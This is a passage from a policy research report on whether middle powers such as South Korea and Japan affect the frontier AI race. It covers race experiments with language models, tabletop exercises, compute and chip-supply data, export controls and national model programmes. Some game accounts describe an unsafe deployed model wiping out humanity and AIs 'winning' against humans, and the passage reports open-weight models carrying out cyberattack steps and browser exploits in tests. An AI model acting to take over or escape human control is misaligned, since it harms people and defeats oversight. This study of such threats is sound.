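| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models took fewer risks as the danger rose, while people barely reduced their risk-taking. Claude Opus 5 responded more strongly, choosing Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk. People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of one model did. Play in the first five rounds fell into eleven typical patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three.

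When the prompt described a company's executive as keen on risk instead of averse to it, the models made Unsafe choices more often, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. The experimenters also measured people's attitudes to risk with a gambling task before the race, but these predicted almost nothing about their choices in it.

It's unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate comprehension test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The test covered only Qwen, so GPT-5-nano's low Unsafe rate could come from caution or from confusion. These results are weak evidence of how states, companies or other models would behave.

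### Exercises with no seat for a middle power

In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments, companies or officials and decide how to respond to a scenario. In some, a moderator decides what happens next. *Intelligence Rising* is one of the best-known games about AI. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed it, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The briefing slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list four roles: the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet, which owns Google.

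After 43 games over four years, the game's facilitators reported that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms", as quoted in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In the games, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. This is much more alarming than an Unsafe step in the laboratory experiments, but these governments are usually superpowers.

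TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Neither side put resources into safety. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity. Nobody plays Taiwan in the standard line-up, so it can't bargain over its chip factories or offer to slow production. Nobody plays the Netherlands or South Korea either, so they can't bargain or offer to slow production.

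RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a series of two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has already done so. All the players advise the US president. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

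Two further reports titled *Infinite Potential* cover a robot insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) and an AI-designed virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). In these exercises too, participants consider how the United States should respond. They can discuss allies, but allies have no moves of their own. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an even narrower exercise in which members of Congress played the United States and an AI agent played China.

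### Exercises that include middle powers

The AI Futures Project's tabletop game has roles for Europe, the two superpowers, the frontier labs, the safety community and the AIs themselves. One player has described two games. In the first, a worried and competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. Even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, would not support its proposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

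The player's account is limited evidence that a middle power's support does little to help a pause that Washington rejects, because it omits what Europe did in either game and whether that made any difference. The second game also began about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to build a coalition, and another participant thought China could have played more boldly.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which only middle powers took part. RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, organised the exercises. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the government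 had backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

The officials could restrict access to the model, strengthen critical infrastructure, warn the public or share intelligence with allies. They spent much of their time considering whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They had no reliable way to test FlowGPT, so they depended on its developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a company they had promoted as a national asset. In the second round, the organisers introduced an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials lost what leverage they'd had over the first one.

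This is arguably the most useful of the exercises for judging sovereign AI, because it puts a middle power in the position many say they want. Paying for a frontier model did not give the state the means to check it, and gave the state a reason to ignore problems with it. But the organisers wrote that predicament into the scenario, so the exercises can't show how often it would arise. The officials thought the state could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from the developer. Shamir and colleagues report what the officials discussed and which preparations they wanted, but no winner or final outcome, so it's impossible to say whether any decision would have ended the crisis.

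Canada took part in a less game-like exercise in March 2025, a one-day workshop in Ottawa that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe in *AI National Security Scenarios*. About 30 participants, including security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, discussed five possible futures for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. Nobody played a country or made moves, so the workshop had no outcome for Canada to change. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that if the leading powers won't cooperate, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later.

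### Stakes, rules and players

The prize in the human experiment was £2, and a setback cost players only their own winnings, whereas real AI developers could harm people outside the race. Someone who gambles with a small bonus might be far more careful with millions of lives, or more reckless if national survival seemed to depend on winning.

The designers' beliefs shape how the exercises end. TIME notes that the team behind *Intelligence Rising* expects powerful and probably dangerous AI within a few years, and built that expectation into the rules. The Paris moderator told players that without safety research, a catastrophe was only a matter of time. He wanted them to leave with a sense of urgency, so the extinction at the end of the game is poor evidence that a real race would end that way.

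Organisers also tend to run each scenario only a few times. Girven, writing about RAND's series in 2025, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, or about six each, and described the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. To learn what a middle power adds, organisers would have to run the same scenario many times with and without anyone playing that country, because a single bold or timid player could otherwise account for the difference.

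The officials in Berlin, The Hague or Paris know better than online volunteers how their governments work, but they still played for only a few hours and had nothing at stake. A real cabinet that acted against its own national AI company would also face the company's lawyers and the next election.

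## Measurements: who holds the compute, the chips and the models

The formal models suggest that a new competitor matters most when it is close to the leaders. The middle powers are far behind in compute, money and finished AI models, and the United States is taking a growing share of new compute. But the leaders depend on middle powers, because nobody can currently make a leading AI chip without Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Taiwanese factories.

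### Computing power by country

Customs records give the most complete picture of where AI chips go. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so researchers can track them from there and add the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses this method and estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) draws on the same data in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* and reports that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher, at 18%, when measured by number of chips, because many of its chips are weak.

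*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a list of 500 large computing clusters from public information. The United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. The list is only a sample, and China publishes little about its clusters, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

Both methods leave the middle powers with a small share, but the customs figure of 18% probably flatters them. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which a count by declared destination would place in Malaysia. In a separate study of smuggling, Epoch AI estimated that China had received between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents this way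 by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.)

Many of the chips physically located in middle powers belong to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's count of chip purchases. The count doesn't record where the chips are or who uses them. Chips in a Microsoft data centre in Sweden are included in Microsoft's total, as are those in Virginia. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers rent the chips they train on.

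In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring the share of a country's compute that the country controls. They haven't yet calculated this for any country. To do so, they would have to decide whether a country controls chips that it owns but needs an American licence to replace.

A national total is also a poor guide to whether anyone in the country can train a frontier model. Even worldwide, the top laboratories probably don't use most AI compute, according to Epoch AI. A country could have thousands of chips in dozens of buildings, all used to run models for customers, and still have no single site large enough for a big training run.

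### Japan's cluster and Colossus 2

Japan plans to build a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips for Noetra, a consortium that the government selected to build models for robotics, according to Brookings. The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In July 2025 Elon Musk said that its first batch would be 550,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, the generation before Rubin.

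The comparison below converts the chips using Nvidia's published speeds for 8-bit arithmetic. It assumes that each Rubin chip draws about 3 kilowatts and each older chip about 1.8 kilowatts, including a share of the rack's other equipment but not cooling.

| | Japan's planned cluster | Colossus 2, first batch | Japan as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 27,500 | 550,000 | 5% |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 8.8 | 2.5 | |
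| Total H100-equivalents | about 240,000 | about 1.4 million | about 18% |
| Power | about 80 megawatts | about 1,000 megawatts | about 8% |

Japan's cluster compares much better on computing power than on number of chips, because its chips are newer. It would also be slightly larger than the average among the world's largest AI data centers. Liang (2026) reports that the more than 60 largest had about 12 million H100-equivalents between them in July 2026, or roughly 200,000 each. China had only three of these sites, and one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

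The cluster could take Japan across the threshold of 10^26 operations that Schwab and colleagues used to define a middle power. Its 27,500 chips, running at a third of their peak speed, could perform that many operations in one to five weeks, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A model trained with that much compute would not necessarily be good.

Keeping up would be much harder. The 12 million H100-equivalents were about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, so Japan's cluster would have been about half a percent of the total. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in a single quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, it ships the equivalent of Japan's cluster every eleven days. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so the share of world compute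 a cluster would provide shrinks while it is being built.

These conversions all use peak speed, which isn't the same as useful work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew only 2.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and faster connections. The table may therefore understate what Japan would get from its Rubin chips.

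### Money

American companies and investors put nearly $286 billion of private money into AI in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures that Brookings cites. Britain, one of the strongest middle powers on this measure, attracted $4.5 billion in 2024, when the American total was $109 billion.

The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money, so the real gap between the two leaders is smaller than 23 to 1. The same omission probably makes the Gulf states look weaker than they are, since much of their AI money comes from state funds. The omission matters less for Britain or Canada, where public AI budgets are small compared with American private investment.

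Capital spending is a better guide to who is building data centres. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The EU's tender for large AI computing sites is meant to raise €30 billion, two-thirds of it from private investors. Even if the full amount were raised and spent in one year, it would be about 5% of the five companies' spending. Some of the companies' money will go to warehouses, ordinary cloud services and sites outside the US, but even after a generous deduction for these, their spending would be far larger than the EU's.

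The cost of staying at the frontier also rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A government that can afford one frontier training run this year could therefore pay for at most half of one next year with the same budget. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that chip production limits how fast anyone can add compute in 2026, so a late entrant would have to outbid existing customers for chips or wait behind them.

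### Notable models

South Korea stands out among the middle powers when researchers count models instead of chips or dollars. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or frequent citation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted the 2025 models on that list in February 2026. Brookings reports that South Korea's science ministry later published higher numbers, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the list.

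| Country | 2025 models, February 2026 count | 2025 models, ministry's later count |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Canada, France, United Kingdom | 1 each | not given |

LG AI Research made four of the five South Korean models in the earlier count, so the country's third place depended largely on one company. A model counts for a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries counts for both. People choose the entries by hand, so a difference of two or three models between countries means little.

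A count of models gives a small model with a clever new method the same weight as the largest one in the world. Dror Poleg used the same list but added up the training compute of each year's models. The United States and China account for nearly all of that compute. South Korea's eight models show that it has capable researchers and companies willing to publish, but they don't mean it is close to the leaders.

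### The lag in months

One measure of the lag is the size of the largest training run. Schwab and colleagues found no middle-power developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was already above that level in February 2025, so the middle powers were at least 17 months behind. A follower can partly make up for this lag in scale by copying methods that the leaders had to discover.

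Test scores come closer to measuring what a model can do. In January 2026 LG's K-EXAONE scored 32 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind several Chinese open-weight models and OpenAI's best model, which scored about 50. Epoch AI estimated around that time that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, so South Korea's lag was probably longer. South Korean developers have since released four more models that Epoch AI lists as notable, but Brookings still judges the country's models weaker than the best American and Chinese ones.

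The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores about 150. A middle-power laboratory that matched GPT-5 in November 2026 would thus have been 15 months behind by the calendar. But the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace the 24-point gap equals more than 20 months of progress. The second figure is larger because recent progress has been faster than that average pace, so a follower's lag can change without the follower doing anything.

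Benchmark scores can also make a model look more useful than it is. In 2025 METR had an AI agent attempt 18 real software tasks. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found that none of it was ready to use. If a middle power's developer tunes a model to do well on public benchmarks, the gap in practical usefulness may be larger than the gap in scores.

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones can vary between hacking tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests that the British and American government institutes ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that any middle power could download. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious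 kind of attack, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about twenty. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so customers would not have got the same performance from those models.

The lag matters for racing, but misuse depends on what a model can do in absolute terms. Bogaart and colleagues report that researchers at Epoch AI, testing on isolated machines, had another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A middle-power laboratory could be a year and a half behind, too far back to worry OpenAI or Anthropic, and still publish a model that helps criminals.

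### What the leaders buy from middle powers

The balance looks very different further up the supply chain. The equipment, materials and memory shares below are company or industry estimates from 2023 to 2025.

| Product | Main middle-power suppliers | Approximate world share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Machines that coat and develop wafers | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 90% |
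| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating | several Japanese firms | 90% |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan) | 50% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80% |
| Contract chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% |

The memory figure is from Counterpoint Research for the second quarter of 2025, when SK Hynix had 62% of shipments, Samsung 17% and Micron of the United States the rest. Their shares change quickly as each company releases new products. The TSMC figure is from The Asset, a financial magazine, and understates the company's importance for AI because the market it measures includes chips for cars and washing machines. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, although some production has begun in the United States.

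A high market share does not by itself give a supplier power over its customers. Micron could not replace the South Korean memory makers soon, but it already makes memory and could expand. ASML has no such rival, but it makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and Brookings notes that American export rules can reach equipment made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands would therefore put ASML's own production at risk if it stopped shipments to the United States.

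It also matters whether a country has the company or the factory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record both where companies are based and where they operate. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, but four positions involve production or operations in Vietnam. A government can inspect or close a factory on its soil and regulate a company headquartered there, but Liu and Turobov stress that neither connection is enough to establish control.

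Epoch AI modeled a crisis over Taiwan and a break in trade by tracing chips through the wider economy, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor shortage as the United States. Middle-power suppliers thus seem better placed to put pressure on China than on the United States, where most frontier models come from.

### The Dutch and Japanese export controls

So far, they have used that position mainly against China, and at American request. In the first case, the Trump administration lobbied the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping one EUV machine to a Chinese customer that had ordered it. The Dutch did not renew the export licence when it expired in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

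In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the American equipment for making them. Chinese factories could still order equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, while American toolmakers lost the business. In January 2023 President Biden met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers in Washington, and later that month officials from the three countries agreed on the outline of joint controls but did not publish the agreement.

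Japan and the Netherlands, both US allies, then wrote their own export rules without naming China. From 23 July 2023, Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, etching and inspecting wafers, with easier procedures for 42 countries and regions, not including China. From 1 September, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion machines, which rank just below its EUV machines. In September 2024, the Dutch government extended the requirement to two older models that the United States had already restricted.

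Three days after the Dutch published their rule, China responded by announcing export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. But ASML benefited from strong sales of the machines it could still sell to China, as Chinese factories stocked up. In the first half of 2024, China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales.

The controls did not stop Chinese progress. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had produced without EUV machines. Making such chips in large numbers has been harder. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and says its share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI attributes this to American export controls in general, so it is unclear how much is due to the Dutch and Japanese rules. But Huawei's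 problem is largely manufacturing, and those rules cover machines that American companies could not have withheld by themselves.

In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory going to China, including memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea with American technology. The controls covered this memory even though South Korea had passed no matching law.

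The Dutch and Japanese controls are good evidence that a middle power can slow a frontier competitor, at least when a superpower wants it to and the competitor is China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, holding back the runner-up lets the leader be more careful. But neither government made its cooperation conditional on how American developers would use their lead, and the controls did not limit what those developers could train.

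## Case reports: South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan already affect frontier AI by supplying memory, materials and machines. Both governments now pay companies to build AI models at home. South Korean ministers set out to nearly match the world's best models, while Japan's main programme is for AI that controls robots.

### South Korea's knockout contest

South Korea's science ministry launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies can adapt for their own products. The project's original goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading frontier models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

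The project is a knockout contest. The ministry picked five consortia, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the startup Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It supplied them with Nvidia chips and eliminates the weaker ones after each evaluation. In January 2026 it cut Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry decided that Naver Cloud's model was not independent enough because its image-processing component used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A consortium led by another startup, Motif Technologies, took the vacant place.

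In August the ministry eliminated Motif too, although its model scored highest of the four on the Artificial Analysis index. Motif 3 scored 47, ahead of Upstage's Solar Open2 at 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 at 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 at 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China.

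Motif lost because of the scoring. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The Artificial Analysis index made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). If the ministry simply scaled the index scores, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth only 4 points. The best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the expert reviews and 5 points apart in the user reviews, which was enough to cancel that lead. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said Motif had done less well on usability. Motif objected, but by October only LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remained.

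The decision removed the project's most capable model, so it is better evidence of the ministry's priorities than the 95% target is. A government interested only in reaching the frontier would probably have kept Motif.

Ryu also said the gap to the world's best models had narrowed since the first round. LG's scores are not enough to confirm this. K-EXAONE scored 32 in January and its successor scored 31 in August, but Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so the two scores may not be comparable. Some critics suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation.

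The state is providing too few chips for a frontier training run. The ministry promised the remaining teams about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from about 768. 안 reports that officials put the six-month rental cost at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team, which makes sense only if each team gets about 1,000 chips. That many chips, running for six months at a third of their peak speed, could perform roughly 1.2 to 2.4 × 10^25 operations, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. This is at most a quarter of the 10^26 frontier threshold, though a team can add chips of its own.

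### A second programme with "frontier" in its name

The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027, but it has already decided the contest is not enough and plans a separate frontier AI programme with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, starting in March 2027. It will invite applications once parliament passes the 2027 budget and choose the recipients around February, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026).

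The public money is an equity investment, and companies must match it with private funding. The ministry has allotted 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the programme aims to compete with leading Chinese open-source models. American developers are ahead of those models, so the programme is aiming for the second tier. Even with the matching private funds, it would have about $7 billion, or 1% of what the five largest American cloud and internet companies expected to invest in 2026 alone.

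The new chips would still greatly increase South Korea's computing power. At 8.8 H100-equivalents each, the figure used above for Japan's cluster, they would equal about 88,000 H100s. They could perform 10^26 operations in three to fourteen weeks, so South Korea, like Japan, might cross the frontier threshold without catching up with the leaders.

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon justified the second programme partly by cybersecurity threats. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government also acknowledged the AI landscape had changed, particularly after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. This is evidence of racing pressure from the leader on a follower, since an American model with strong hacking abilities helped persuade a middle power to spend more on its own models.

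South Korea wants both independence and AI close to the frontier, and critics doubt that it can pay for both. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the contest's winners with little purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the ministry to define its target and timetable first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

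### South Korea between Nvidia, Washington and China

The chips in both programmes come from Nvidia, and American export law applies to them. In October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips: about 50,000 each to the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 to Naver. The three teams left in the contest use the equivalent of about 1% of that order. Most of the rest will go to factories, cars and commercial cloud services. Upstage works with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, but the ministry chose Nvidia for the new programme.

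The dependence is mutual, since Nvidia needs Korean high-bandwidth memory. But Seoul would find it hard to use this as a threat against Washington, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in Xi'an and Wuxi, China, that need American equipment. At the end of 2025 the United States replaced the companies' open-ended permission to import this equipment with annual licences, so Washington can now put pressure on the plants every year.

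China is also South Korea's largest trading partner, so siding fully with the United States would be expensive too. South Korea has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, but Korean companies still sell ordinary memory chips to Chinese customers. The country builds its own models, aligns with the United States on the most advanced chips and keeps as much of the Chinese market as American rules allow. This combination doesn't fit neatly into any of Chatham House's four strategies.

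### Safety work in South Korea, and the missing evidence of a race

South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The institute studies the risks of advanced AI and tests models, and the AI Basic Act gives it a legal basis. A figure for its spending is missing, so it can't be compared with the cost of the model programmes. The frontier programme's entire 4.7 trillion won goes to chips and training data, with nothing earmarked for safety. Funding for safety could come from another budget or from the companies.

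Safety played some part in the contest. The ministry said evaluators had rated LG's model highly for reliability and risk management. Ryu declined to give detailed scores, so it's unclear how much this helped LG, or whether a team with a capable but unsafe model would have been eliminated. The answer matters more as the models improve, because the teams have published their models' weights.

The ministry is also paying for a cybersecurity model, which is more obviously dual-use. In September it chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud, the company it had cut in January, to build the model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). The model could help Korean companies find flaws in their software before criminals do, but the same skill helps attackers, so the risk depends heavily on who gets access.

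No evidence has come to light that the Korean programmes made any American or Chinese developer move faster. For example, no executive is known to have cited a Korean model as a reason to release early, and no internal plan is known to have changed after one appeared. An effect also seems unlikely, because nine American and Chinese models ranked above the best Korean one and their developers were competing with each other.

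South Korea speeds up American AI development through its ordinary exports of memory chips. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK for its Stargate data centres, with a target of up to 900,000 memory wafers a month. High-bandwidth memory is in short supply, so extra Korean production lets American developers add compute sooner. This effect would continue even if the ministry cancelled both of its model programmes.

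### Noetra and the case for robots

Japan's largest model programme belongs to Noetra, a company with 44 investors and four core members: Sony, the telecoms company SoftBank Corp., NEC and Honda. The state will pay it 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) this fiscal year and about 1 trillion yen ($6.1 billion) over five years, according to Asia Times. The programme, called FRONTia, has a development track led by Noetra and a more exploratory research track led by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology.

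Noetra's engineers are on loan from its member companies and from partners such as the AI company Preferred Networks. Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* sets out three stages of development. The first, starting this fiscal year, is to build a reasoning model with a good command of Japanese. The second is to build a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028. The third, due by fiscal 2030, is to build a model that understands space and other physical properties well enough to work in the real world, the field the Japanese government calls physical AI.

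Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, prefers this approach to a Japanese ChatGPT, arguing that Japan has data that others lack, from factories, care for the elderly, disaster response and the dismantling of the Fukushima nuclear plant. Sensors that work in high radiation, for example, produce records that no one can scrape from the internet. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, adds that Japan is short of workers and strong in robotics, but still struggles to compete with the most advanced models. GENIAC (2026), the industry ministry's support scheme for generative AI, reported both speeches from the launch event in July.

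The other motive is independence. Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's president, warns that a factory could stop if a foreign AI ran its production line and a change in foreign law suddenly cut off access. That risk exists even if the foreign model is better, so Noetra could serve its purpose without reaching the frontier. Asia Times reports that Noetra doesn't aim to compete with OpenAI.

The choice is less of a retreat than it may seem. The first stage is a general language model, and the industry ministry wants to help Japan catch up with the United States and China in AI that controls robots, according to *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. Tamba calls Noetra a "last chance" for the country (Stan 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*), which suggests that he sees Japan as being in a race, though it may be with Chinese robot makers instead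 of American chatbot companies.

The robot strategy could also fail if foreign general-purpose models learn to control machines well with little Japanese data. Noetra's members would then have a system that is more secure than their competitors' but works less well. The members must also pool valuable data without giving away trade secrets, even though many of them compete with each other.

A robot model specialised for factory work is unlikely to be the first system to escape human control, but military uses of robot models bring other dangers. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi listed defence among the uses of physical AI. Separately from Noetra, Preferred Networks is developing AI with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Japan's largest defence contractor, and Asia Times expects drones and counter-drone systems to be among the first products.

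### Nvidia's chips and the wait until 2028

IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes Noetra as "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". According to Verdict, the planned cluster relies on Nvidia for its chips, racks, platform and networking. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the launch event that Japan should not outsource its "national intellectual capital". Japan would own this AI and train it at home, but it would still need an American company and American permission to replace the machines.

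Construction starts in April 2027, and Noetra expects to begin operating the cluster in June 2028. Until then it will use smaller Japanese computing centres. The cluster's planned capacity equals half a percent of the world's compute in July 2026. If world compute keeps doubling every nine months, that share will fall to about a tenth of a percent by the time the cluster opens.

Other Japanese companies try to manage their dependence without removing it. In June 2026 the startup Sakana AI released Fugu, a system that passes tasks to several other companies' models and combines their answers. Sakana says Fugu outperformed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on some planning, coding and testing tasks. However, the system is slow and can cost five times as much as a single leading model. Fugu's customers can keep working if one supplier cuts off access, but the system would get worse if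 the United States restricted all the best American models at once.

### Rapidus

Japan is spending more on chips than on models. Rapidus, founded in 2022, is building a factory in Hokkaido for 2-nanometre processors, the most advanced generation now in mass production. The government had provided Rapidus with 2.6 trillion yen by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). This is more than two and a half times Noetra's five-year budget, and the government plans to raise its support for Rapidus to about 2.9 trillion yen.

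The state has also taken unusual control of Rapidus. It is the largest shareholder, and a golden share lets it veto major decisions, including technology partnerships. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026), the state holds only about 11.5% of the voting rights, but would hold roughly 60% if the company performed badly. If Rapidus succeeds, Tokyo will be able to influence which partners get the company's technology.

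But Rapidus depends on foreign technology too. Its process comes from IBM, whose researchers trained more than 150 Rapidus engineers in New York, and its EUV machine comes from ASML. By July, Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies, but none had committed to a large order. An executive at one potential customer said in 凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026) that the company was hesitant because it already uses TSMC and might not be able to return if it switched to Rapidus and the project failed.

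News from the factory has since been worse. Rapidus has made working transistors but is reportedly struggling to combine them into working memory cells (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). Processors need large numbers of these cells, so this is a serious problem for a company that planned mass production in 2027. Nikkei Asia reported on 3 December that Rapidus would make only standard chips at first and postpone its high-end chips for AI data centres to fiscal 2028 or later (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*).

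Rapidus is unlikely to add noticeably to frontier compute before 2028. If Rapidus eventually succeeds, the world will depend less on Taiwan's factories, and a war there would do less damage to the chip supply. It is hard to say whether that would make a war more or less likely. Leading AI companies could also buy Rapidus chips and grow faster, unless the Japanese government used its veto.

### SoftBank's bet on OpenAI

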